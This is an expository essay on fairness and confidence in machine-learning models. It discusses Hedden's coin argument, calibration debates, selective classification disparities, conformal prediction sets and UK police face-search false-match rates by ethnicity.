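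*The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (2024) measures the difference between the highest and lowest probability of "yes" among all 135 combinations of age, gender and race, and averages it over the same scenarios. This range tends to grow with the number of groups. If incidental effects of wording moved each group's probability independently, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the highest and lowest of 135 groups would typically be about 10 points apart. A score of 0.10 could therefore arise without any consistent preference for a group. The disparity measure from Khan and colleagues has the same problem, but less severely, because it compares far fewer groups at a time.

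### Models that don't expose token probabilities

Tamkin and colleagues worked at Anthropic and could read the probability of "yes" directly. Outside researchers can't do this for Claude, as Yang and colleagues point out, and next-token probabilities mean little for open-ended answers. They are also unreliable when a model reasons at length before it decides, because its first token is then not the decision.

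An alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Testoni and Calixto did. This needs no access to the model's internals, but a few repetitions give only a rough estimate for any one question. If a model gives a second answer 5% of the time, ten attempts will miss it in six cases out of ten, and the model will look certain. Averages over thousands of questions are more precise, but they still tend to overstate certainty. Comparing the two versions in a matched pair is safer than relying on the figure for either one, because the error should be similar in both if the model's true certainty is similar.

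Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence, but a group word may affect the stated confidence more than the answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested this by telling models to answer as people of different genders, races and ages. Accuracy hardly changed, but Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 stated lower confidence when answering as women than as men. GPT-4o showed smaller differences. Because the group word in this test describes the model's role rather than the person being judged, the gap may come from stereotypes about how confidently women speak. It is weak evidence that the model would be less certain about a female patient or borrower.

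## Whether a fair predictor can be more certain about one group

Only the group word changes in a matched pair, but real groups also differ in their records and in how predictable their outcomes are. A model can therefore be more certain about one group even if its predictions don't depend on group membership. If the model is calibrated for both groups, its confidence gap equals its accuracy gap. Philosophers disagree about whether such a gap can be fair, and much of their debate concerns an example about coins.

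### The coins and the rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a population in which each person randomly receives a biased coin and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.

Suppose each room holds 20 people, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

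| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct predictions | 9 + 7 = 16 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A label of 0.125 gives a confidence of 0.875 in tails, so mean confidence in room A is (12 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.875) / 20 = 0.80. The predictor is calibrated in both rooms, since three quarters of the coins labelled 0.75 land heads, and the other labels also match how often their coins land heads. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are still both 20 percentage points higher in room A than in the other room.

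Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. The predictor that reads the labels is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant feature, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well.
3. This predictor violates equal accuracy, even though the base rates are equal.

Equal accuracy is therefore not necessary for fairness. Hedden uses the same argument against ten of eleven proposed criteria, including the two balance conditions and equal false-positive rates (the predictor's rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B). The argument does not rule out the eleventh, calibration within groups. Equal confidence is not on Hedden's list, but the argument also applies to it because the predictor violates it. The argument would not have ruled out base rate tracking, which Eva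 proposed a year later, because the mean score is 0.50 in both rooms.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. A critic might say that predictions about coins can't be unfair because they affect nobody. Hedden replies that a critic who says this has already granted that the predictor is fair. Even if we attached prizes to the predictions, the predictor still wouldn't treat anyone differently because of their room.

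The argument also works without coins. If we randomly assign people to rooms and score them with any calibrated tool that predicts reoffending, whatever features it uses, some assignments will make the tool more accurate for one room than for another. Injustice may have shaped those people's features, but the tool is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

### What a gap can still be evidence of

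Hedden acknowledges that races and sexes, unlike rooms, have histories of oppression, and that membership in them influences people's features and behaviour. Hedden also allows that violating a criterion may be some evidence of unfairness, such as a model's reliance on group membership or a proxy for it. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many clear and unclear cases we should expect in each group.

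A large gap between real groups is evidence of a cause other than chance. Randomly dividing the 40 people above into two rooms of 20 would produce this arrangement about once in 138 billion attempts. With thousands of people in each room, random division would leave almost no gap. A 20-point gap between thousands of men and thousands of women therefore has some other cause, and the coin example shows only that this cause need not be a fault in the predictor.

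### Why the best model for each group performs unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe causes that could produce such a gap in practice. They study the best possible model, which outputs the true probability of the outcome given a person's features. They distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ (the examples here are invented):

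| How the groups differ | Example | Does knowing the group improve predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Their features differ, but the same features carry the same risk (covariate shift) | Older patients have higher blood pressure, but a given pressure is equally dangerous at any age | No |
| Their features are alike but carry different risks (outcome shift) | Two towns have similar blood pressure, but one has polluted air that the records omit | Yes |
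| The outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both (label shift) | A disease is more common in one region and has the same symptoms everywhere | Yes |
| The outcome is equally common but looks different (presentation shift) | A disease is equally common in both sexes but causes different symptoms | Yes |

In none of these cases, or in combinations of them, does being the best possible model guarantee equal performance across groups.

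One of their simulations shows how large the difference can be. Each case has a single feature, x, which follows a bell curve centred on −2 in one group and on 0 in the other. In both groups the chance of a positive outcome is

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/2}}$$

At x = −2 this chance is 0.27, so predicting a negative outcome is right 73% of the time. At x = 0 it is 0.50, and no model can do better than guess. From these settings we can calculate that the best possible model has an accuracy and mean confidence of about 72% for the first group and 60% for the second. The 12-point gap arises because the second group has more cases near 0. Scarce data does not explain it, since the researchers trained their models on 50,000 cases, and the same rule applies to both groups.

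Pfohl and colleagues test whether features explain a gap by reweighting the whole population so that its features match those of one group. They then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population and on the group. In the simulations, reweighting removed the difference in loss only under covariate shift and in a case where the two groups' features barely overlapped.

They also tried the method on Californian census data. The recorded features explained more of the differences between ethnic groups when the task was to predict income than when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, knowing a person's ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group.

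They advise evaluators to keep reporting results by group, but to add comparisons of this kind and choose the control variables based on knowledge of how the data arose. They also warn that the method can mislead when a model is poor. Under covariate shift, even a very bad model that ignores group membership will perform equally well across groups for people with the same features, so it passes the test as the best model does. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that the model fits the data well.

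The analysis also assumes that the data represent the population. Another simulation drops this assumption. Its dataset keeps 80% of negative cases from both groups, but only 50% of positive cases from one group and 25% from the other. For people whose true chance of a positive outcome is 0.5, the chance appears in the dataset to be 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. A model that fits the dataset perfectly would predict a negative outcome for all of them, with a confidence of 0.62 for the first group and 0.76 for the second. The correct confidence is 0.5 for both groups, but the model would look calibrated on any test data collected in the same way.

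### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object in *People are not coins* that Hedden's predictor uses an unusual kind of probability. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often they reoffend, so a risk tool has to rely on what other people did.

They argue that this difference matters morally. An insurer could set a driver's premium from the driver's own accident record, or from the records of other people of similar age and gender. The second method makes the driver pay for how others drive. Several moral philosophers defend the principle that we should treat people as individuals, and the second method conflicts with it. The principle is not absolute, since a doctor in an emergency may use statistics about a patient's race if doing so improves the chance of saving the patient's life.

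On this view, a prediction based on other people's data needs a justification that a prediction based on a coin's label does not. Viganò and colleagues suggest that this justification might succeed only if errors harm different groups proportionately. A criterion such as equalized odds could then be necessary for fair predictions about people, even though it isn't for coins. They don't claim to know which one. Since nearly all neural classifiers learn from many people's data, the objection would apply to nearly all of them.

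Hedden's second version of the argument is the best answer to the objection about where the probabilities come from. In that version, the reoffending tool can learn from other people's records, and the argument still holds. If judging people by others' behaviour is wrong, it is wrong in both rooms, and nobody is wronged because of their room. A critic can correctly reply that race differs from room assignment, but the objection then rests on the social meaning of race rather than on the source of the probabilities.

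The objection also gives little support to requiring equal confidence, because the predictor would not treat anyone in room B more as an individual by raising its confidence about that room from 0.60 to 0.80.

### Calibrated scores with the information removed

People also differ from Hedden's coins because the coins' labels contain all the relevant information, whereas a person's score depends on which features the developer chooses. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain how a bank could exploit this by scoring applicants on neighbourhood alone and ignoring their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining,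 the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

We can do the same to the rooms by erasing the labels in room B. The predictor then has only the information that half of the room's coins land heads, so it gives everyone there a score of 0.5, which is still calibrated. The table compares this with erasing room A's labels instead. In every cell, accuracy equals mean confidence.

| Labels the predictor can read | Room A | Room B | Gap (A − B) |
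|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Room A only | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Room B only | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

All three predictors are calibrated, but whoever controls the labels can widen the gap or reverse it. If "heads" means that a borrower repays, a bank that lends to everyone with a score of at least 0.55 would approve ten people in room B when their labels are legible, and six of them would repay. Without the labels, it would approve nobody in room B. The harm depends on the threshold. A bank with a threshold of 0.45 would approve all 20 once it could no longer tell them apart.

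This example also shows a limit on what a developer can prove with the analysis by Pfohl and colleagues, which defines the best possible model relative to a given set of features. The bank's model could be the best possible one based on neighbourhoods, but that would not show that the model is fair.

Hedden can accept all of this. The second premise requires a predictor that no other could match, and a predictor with erased labels isn't one. Hedden also says calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. The redlining example therefore doesn't undermine the coin argument, but it does show that we can't infer from calibration alone that a gap is fair.

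Comparing false-positive rates would not reliably reveal that a predictor had discarded information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS data to build a model that predicts violent reoffending and ranks Black and white defendants about equally well. Among Black defendants, 76% of the time, a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who didn't, compared with 75% among white defendants. But the false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then replaced the scores of more and more Black defendants with an average, which in effect discarded information about them. The two false-positive rates became equal only when the model's ranking accuracy for Black defendants had fallen from 76% to 57%, little better than guessing.

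A confidence gap can also fail to reveal that a developer has discarded useful features. Suppose half of a group has a 0.40 chance of reoffending and the other half has a 0.02 chance. The model predicts that nobody will reoffend, and its mean confidence is (0.60 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.79. If the developer discards the feature that separates the two halves, everyone gets a score of 0.21, but mean confidence is still 0.79 and accuracy doesn't change. Averaging calibrated scores lowers mean confidence only when the scores fall on both sides of 0.5, so an unchanged gap is weak evidence that a developer has kept the useful features.

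A calibration test catches some omissions. COMPAS scores don't take gender into account, and Corbett-Davies and Goel show that women with a score of 7 reoffend less than half the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. The omission makes women look riskier than they are. The redlining bank would still pass this test if the groups' default rates matched within each neighbourhood.

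### Predictive justice

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that unequal performance can wrong people even if no decision follows from it. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they propose that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They reason that instruments, datasets and medical research have long treated the better-off as the normal case, and that models that work worse for everyone else help keep it that way. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because of how cameras are built.

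Under this principle, poorer performance is unjust only if it is avoidable. When the predictor can read every label, nobody could predict room B any better, so there is no injustice. Once somebody erases room B's labels, the poorer performance is avoidable, and it is unjust if room B stands for a disadvantaged group. Lazar and Stone also consider the injustice worse when the reason for the poor performance is more objectionable or the organization behind the model is more powerful.

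They agree with Hedden about the original example, where there is no history of injustice and nothing at stake. But they think the game begins to seem unfair if it is repeated with benefits and burdens attached. Hedden considered payoffs and disagreed. Repetition may be the more important change, because a person who is always in room B keeps having bad luck that would be shared evenly in the long run if people were assigned to rooms at random each time.

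Hedden replies more broadly that a fair prediction can have bad effects that are better addressed by other means. If a congestion charge for driving into a city is hard on poorer drivers, the city can cut their taxes instead of changing the charge. Hedden concedes that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that there may then be good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm. In practice, this brings his position close to Lazar and Stone's. They don't want developers to adjust predictions to bring about the developers' own idea of a just society, because they think this could bypass the democratic process.

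The principle does not require equal performance. A model that is 90% accurate for an advantaged group and 75% for a disadvantaged one passes if nobody could do better. Whether it still passes is less clear if a developer could raise the 75% to 80% by letting the 90% fall to 87%, because that depends on which losses count as disproportionate.

Greater certainty about a group does not always benefit its members. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes testing whether evidence would still be informative in a world without the relevant injustices. According to the paper, a predictive policing algorithm fails this test, a camera-based system passes it, and punishing people on evidence that fails is morally worse. If past injustice makes arrests in a poor district easier to predict, the people the model is more certain about may be the ones with grounds for complaint.

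### One person, many groups

Hedden defends calibration by arguing that a score should provide the same evidence whichever group a person belongs to. If 0.8 meant an 80% chance for men and a 60% chance for women, anyone who relied on the scores would treat people differently based on their sex. The philosopher Lily Hu calls this the Same Meaning picture and rejects it in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) because each person belongs to many groups.

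In her example, a tool gives a score of 8 to a 20-year-old white woman called Emily. Among people with that score, 80% of white people have the predicted outcome, as do 80% of Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. But only 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women with that score have it. Although the tool is calibrated by race and by age, we still don't know which of these numbers applies to Emily. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the tool for every possible group would solve it, but only a perfect predictor could be calibrated that way, because for any other predictor we can define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

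The same problem affects confidence gaps. Suppose a medical model is right about 90% of men, 90% of older women and 70% of younger women, with equal numbers of older and younger women. Its confidence is 0.90 for every man and 0.80 for every woman. The model is calibrated for both sexes, so its ten-point confidence gap matches its accuracy gap. But comparing only the sexes hides that the model is underconfident about older women, for whom it is as accurate as for men, and overconfident about younger women.

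A defender of calibration can answer that it was only ever a claim about averages, but Hu thinks this is little comfort to the person who receives the score. She accepts that there may be other reasons to value calibration, such as its use in finding faults. Her objection also applies to other group statistics, including base rate tracking, when people use them to show that a model is fair to an individual. It therefore doesn't support replacing calibration with equal confidence. In practice, a developer who defends a gap as calibrated should also test smaller groups, as far as the data allow.

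The problem doesn't arise for Hedden's coins, because each label gives that coin's chance of landing heads, and nothing else about the coin's owner is relevant. The example therefore makes calibration look more informative about individuals than it is in practice.

### When scores make one group worse off

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) ask who is worse off because of scores and avoid the question of what the scores mean. They count a practice as unfair if it wrongfully discriminates, which normally requires that it make members of one group worse off because they belong to that group. By this standard, fairness requires calibration in some uses but not in others.

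In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates the chance that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and skipping it is worth 0. If the chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains an average of 0.25 per film. Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, up to a maximum of 1. He then watches every film with a true chance above 0.3, and his average gain falls to 0.21. If the service overestimates the chances for men in general in this way, it discriminates against them.

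Loi and Heitz note that miscalibration does no harm if it never moves a score across the threshold, though they think this is unlikely. But with two classes, a wrong temperature never moves a score across 0.5, so Bob would watch the same films even if the service doubled all his logits. Loi and Heitz also consider a user who could read a book worth 0.5 instead, and who should therefore watch a film only if p is above 0.75. If Bob had that option, doubled logits would lead him to watch films with a true chance as low as 0.63, and his average gain would fall from 0.563 to 0.549. False confidence can therefore reduce his gain, though only slightly in this case, even when it doesn't change any predicted class.

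Their second case is a judge who decides on parole using "high risk" and "low risk" labels. The cutoffs differ for men and women to make both error rates equal across the sexes, so "high risk" corresponds to a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz see no discrimination here because they assume that equal error rates leave men and women equally well off. This case is weaker evidence against calibration than it first appears, because only the labels are miscalibrated. The scores behind them are calibrated for both sexes, so the case doesn't show that a judge could safely rely on miscalibrated probabilities.

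Measuring benefit in this way also shows what a gap between calibrated groups can cost. Let the coins' labels be the chances that the people in the two rooms will enjoy a film. In room A, 12 of the 20 films are worth watching, at 0.5 each, for an average gain of 0.30. In room B, ten are worth watching, at 0.2 each, for an average gain of 0.10. With room B's labels erased, the gain there is zero. Whenever scores are calibrated and users would enjoy half of the films,

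$$\text{average gain} = \text{mean confidence} - 0.5$$

A confidence gap of 20 points is then a 20-point gap in benefit, so a service can be calibrated for both sexes and still leave men worse off than women. By Loi and Heitz's standard, whether this is discrimination depends on its cause. The service does not treat men worse because they are men if their tastes are simply harder to predict, but it may well do so if it recorded fewer useful details about them.

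### What each side must concede

The gap alone doesn't prove unfairness. As with equal uncertainty, a developer without new information could close the gap only by misstating the model's confidence or by worsening its predictions for one group. For example, the predictor could ignore a random two thirds of room A's labels, which would lower both confidence and accuracy there to 0.60 and keep the scores calibrated. In the film example, people in room A would then gain 0.10 instead of 0.30, and people in room B would still gain 0.10.

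Calibration doesn't prove that the gap is fair, since the predictor with room B's labels erased is also calibrated. Anyone defending the gap also has to show that the data represent the population, that the scores remain calibrated within smaller groups, and that no available feature or further data would substantially improve predictions for the group the model is less certain about. Even a model that meets these conditions may work less well for one group, and that group's members can reasonably ask for a remedy, whether or not the model is the cause.

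The two sides can still disagree about how hard a developer must look for better information. A lender might predict repayment more accurately for people with thin credit files if it paid to collect their rent records. Lazar and Stone's principle would count strongly in favour of collecting them if those people are systematically disadvantaged, and even more strongly if the lender is powerful. Hedden's argument doesn't settle whether the lender should collect them, because in the example every coin already has its label.

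## When confidence decides who is approved, flagged or passed to a human

Better records cost money, so many organizations use a cheaper method, called selective classification. They accept a model's answer when its confidence passes a threshold and send the other cases to a person. A difference in confidence between groups can then lead to a difference in treatment, even if everyone faces the same threshold.

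Suppose a council uses a classifier to decide who is eligible for housing benefit. The council accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the other claims to a caseworker. Of 1,000 claims from men, 800 get a confidence of 0.95 and 200 get 0.65. Of 1,000 claims from women, 400 get 0.95 and 600 get 0.65. The classifier is calibrated for both sexes, so for each sex it is correct on 95% of the claims with a confidence of 0.95 and 65% of those with a confidence of 0.65.

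Now suppose a fault raises its confidence in the women's harder claims from 0.65 to 0.85 without changing any answer:

| | Men | Women, calibrated | Women, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy before any review | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Automatic answers | 800 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Claims sent to a caseworker | 200 | 600 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that nobody checks | 40 | 20 | 230 |

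When the classifier is calibrated, its automatic answers are equally reliable for both sexes. Women wait for a caseworker three times as often as men, but they get half as many unchecked wrong answers. After the fault, no woman waits, but 230 women get a wrong answer that nobody checks. The confidence gap has also disappeared, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

The average gap also doesn't show how many people a threshold affects. The hospital classifier gives every man a confidence of 0.90 and every woman 0.80. At a threshold of 0.80, everyone gets an automatic answer, but at 0.81 only the men do and every woman has to wait.

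### When waiting helps and when it hurts

Whether the calibrated classifier leaves women worse off depends partly on the caseworkers. If caseworkers never make mistakes, 40 men and 20 women get a wrong decision. If they get 10% of their cases wrong, the totals are 60 men and 80 women. The totals are equal when caseworkers are wrong 5% of the time, which is also the error rate of the automatic answers.

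Whether review helps or burdens eligible people also depends on what the classifier would have decided. Suppose it would have made the same decision on all 600 of the women's harder claims and been wrong about 210. If it would have refused them all, careful review gets 210 eligible women money that they would otherwise have lost. If it would have approved them all, review delays payment to 390 eligible women and stops payment to 210 who are not eligible.

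The council could therefore automate approvals of claims but not refusals. An eligible person with a low score would then wait longer, but their claim could not be refused without someone checking it.

If caseworkers have time for only 400 claims and start with those in which the classifier is least confident, its overconfidence about women also affects men. When the classifier is calibrated, 800 claims tie at 0.65, and a random choice among them would give 300 places to women and 100 to men. After the fault, all 200 of the men's harder claims come first, leaving only 200 places for women. Careful caseworkers would find about 140 errors either way, but the number found in women's claims would fall from 105 to 70.

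### Selective classification in practice

In the calibrated example, the threshold closes the accuracy gap. The classifier correctly classifies 89% of men and 77% of women overall, but its automatic answers are right 95% of the time for both. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that with real networks, a threshold often widened the gap.

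They used five datasets in which a network can learn a misleading shortcut. For example, most blond people in a collection of celebrity photographs are women, so a network may treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. The researchers divided each dataset by both the right answer and the misleading attribute, which makes blond men one group and blond women another. They then raised the confidence threshold and followed the accuracy of the group that had the lowest accuracy at the start:

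| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Worst group's accuracy as the network abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung or not | Chest tube or other support device | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
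| MultiNLI | How two sentences are logically related | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of the examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The worst group's error rate was 1.5 times the next-worst group's before abstention and five times after.

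The chest X-rays show why this could be dangerous. Doctors use chest tubes to treat fluid around the lung, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, including some who are undiagnosed and untreated. If its confidence that they are healthy is above the threshold, they will not be passed to a doctor.

### How the margin distribution decides who benefits

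Jones and colleagues explain these results with a signed margin. With two classes, this is half the absolute difference between the two logits, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 has a signed margin of +0.69 or −0.69. Raising the confidence threshold removes answers on both sides of zero, so accuracy improves only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

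If F(t) is the share of a group's signed margins that are no greater than t, accuracy at a threshold τ is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

Take three invented groups whose signed margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

| Average signed margin | Accuracy, no cut-off | Accuracy, cut-off 0.8 | Accuracy, cut-off 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.00 | 84.1% | 93.2% | 97.9% |
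| +0.25 | 59.9% | 65.6% | 72.3% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 34.4% | 27.7% |

In the bottom row, most of the confident answers are wrong, so raising the cut-off lowers accuracy. If 90% of cases come from the top row and 10% from the bottom, a cut-off of 0.8 raises overall accuracy from 80% to 89% but lowers the minority's accuracy from 40% to 34%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would think the cut-off was working well.

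Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the bell curve, abstaining raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. This fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. It does not explain Waterbirds or the chest X-rays, where the worst group started above 50% but its margins were skewed towards confident mistakes.

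Calibration within groups would limit the accuracy gap between them. If a model is calibrated for two groups, the answers it gives at a cut-off of 0.8 are right at least 80% of the time for each group, so their accuracy can differ by at most 20 points. At a cut-off of 0.95, the limit is 5 points. In the table, the model is calibrated only for the group in the top row.

However, calibration for men does not ensure that a confidence cut-off will improve accuracy for blond men, because that group is defined partly by the correct label. Suppose a network gives 1,000 men a 1% chance of being blond, and 10 of them are. It gives another 20 men a 60% chance, and 12 of them are. The network is calibrated for men, and without a cut-off it classifies 12 of the 22 blond men correctly. With a cut-off of 0.8, it classifies only the first 1,000 men and labels them all "not blond". Its accuracy for men rises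 from 98.2% to 99%, but it is now wrong about every blond man it classifies.

The gap between men and women that Jones and colleagues found is therefore closer to a gap in missed cases than to a gap in accuracy. It is still a serious problem when the missed cases are patients with fluid around the lung.

### Comparing the network with even-handed abstention

When an accuracy gap widens after abstention, the widening could have been unavoidable. To test this, Jones and colleagues compared each network with a hypothetical one that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions evenly over the groups. Suppose a threshold removes 30% of all right answers and 70% of all wrong ones. Removing the same shares from each group would raise a group with 65% accuracy to 81% and a group with 90% accuracy to 95%, shrinking the gap from 25 points to 14.

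The real networks did substantially worse than the even-handed version for the worst group, and the results were similar when confidence was measured with Monte Carlo dropout instead. The researchers also prove that matching the even-handed version is hard when the initial gap is large. If a network misclassifies 40% of the worst group and 10% of everyone else, near-ties must be at least four times as common in the worst group, because otherwise a low threshold removes too few of that group's errors.

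They tested Group DRO as a remedy, the same training method that raised the ECE for most identity groups in the toxicity study. With this method, the groups' accuracies and margins became much more alike, and the worst group's accuracy then rose as the network abstained more. Group DRO needs group labels during training. A developer who uses it should check calibration again before choosing a threshold.

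Jones and colleagues tested older networks such as BERT and ResNet-50, so their figures are a poor guide to current models. But confident errors can still get past a threshold, as GPT-4.1-mini's extra mistakes did in the 2026 medical-question study. Jones and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of the answers the networks gave. They left the downsides of abstaining, and how these are divided between groups, to later research.

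### Prediction sets

When a model is uncertain, it can give a person a short list of possible answers instead of no answer. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer takes labelled cases that the model was not trained on and scores how badly the right answer to each fits the model's output. The score can be, for example, 1 minus the softmax probability of the right answer. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the developer uses the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If that score is 0.85, the list for a new case includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For the chest X-ray with outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the list would be healthy and pneumonia.

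The guarantee holds even if the softmax probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones. But it applies only to coverage, the share of lists that contain the right answer, averaged over the whole population. A method with 90% coverage overall could have 94% for younger patients and 83% for older ones. Researchers have therefore proposed equalized coverage, which requires the same coverage for each group, as a fairness standard. A developer can achieve it by running the procedure separately for each group.

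Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested what this does to the people who use the lists. They recruited 600 participants, 200 for each of three tasks:

- naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options and results compared by the age group of the person shown
- naming a person's occupation from a written biography, with 10 options and results compared by gender
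- naming the emotion in a voice recording, with 8 options and results compared by the speaker's gender

For each task, 50 participants worked without help and 150 saw lists of possible answers, with 50 participants for each of three methods of making the lists. Each participant answered 50 questions after some practice. Those with lists also saw the expected coverage, but not the softmax probabilities. All three methods had a coverage target of 90%. "Standard" means ordinary conformal prediction, and "equalized" means a separate calibration for each group. The third method, average-k, includes every answer above a softmax cut-off chosen to give a certain average list length.

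| Task | Lists | Largest coverage gap | Largest gap in average list length | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Standard | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Equalized | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Standard | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Equalized | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
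| Voices | Standard | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Equalized | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

The last column compares how much the lists helped with different groups. With equalized lists, the odds of a correct answer for photographs of younger people were 37% higher than without help, but the odds for photographs of older people were 9% lower. Dividing 1.37 by 0.91 gives a ratio of 1.51. A ratio of 1 would mean the lists helped equally with every group.

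Equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the length of the lists. A common threshold tends to cover a hard group less often, and the only way to raise that group's coverage with the same model is to add answers to its lists. Equalizing coverage therefore gave the longest lists to the groups that were already hardest for the model. Longer lists help people less, and earlier research by some of the same team found that people were most accurate when the list had a single answer.

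### How far the experiments support equal list lengths

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the voice task, each condition had about 1,250 answers per gender. If participants were right about 70% of the time, a ratio of up to about 1.27 could occur by chance even if the lists helped both genders equally, so the ratio of 1.28 is weak evidence by itself. The effect had the same direction in three different tasks, which is more persuasive, as is the mechanism. I think the experiments are good evidence that equal coverage does not ensure equal benefit, and weaker evidence that it usually makes matters worse.

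Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing list lengths instead, or the share of lists with a single answer, because both tracked the benefits much better than coverage did. But equal lengths do not guarantee equal benefits either. The average-k lists for biographies had almost the same average length for men and women, but the largest ratio of benefits in that task.

However, if older patients are harder for the model to classify, lists of equal length will omit the right answer more often for them. A doctor who has read that the lists contain the right answer 90% of the time will trust them too much for these patients. Participants in the experiments could notice unreliable lists because they learned the right answer after every question, but a doctor may not learn it for months. The choice resembles the one between calibrated and equal confidence, since a shorter list is more useful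 only if the missing answers do little harm.

Small groups make equalized coverage harder to achieve. Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that dividing the labelled cases between groups leaves fewer for each calibration, so the actual coverage is more likely to fall below the target.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual fairness to prediction sets. For each possible answer, the method scores each version of the person, such as male and female, and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. Every version then gets the same prediction set, and coverage for the whole population still meets the target. The method needs a causal model of how sex or ethnicity affects the other features, and establishing that model is much harder than changing one word in a matched pair. It also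 doesn't make prediction sets equally large or equally reliable for men and women as groups.

### The threshold in UK police face searches

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face from sources such as security cameras or phones. The software compares the new image with each photograph and returns those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. This score is not a softmax probability, and a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two images show the same person, although news reports have called the cutoff a confidence threshold.

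For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between three ethnic groups and between men and women. When the person was in the database, the software nearly always ranked the right photograph first. The groups differed much more in searches for people who were not there. The table gives the share of those searches that returned at least one false match, with the share of searches for people in the database that found the right person in the second column:

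| Threshold | Right person found | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
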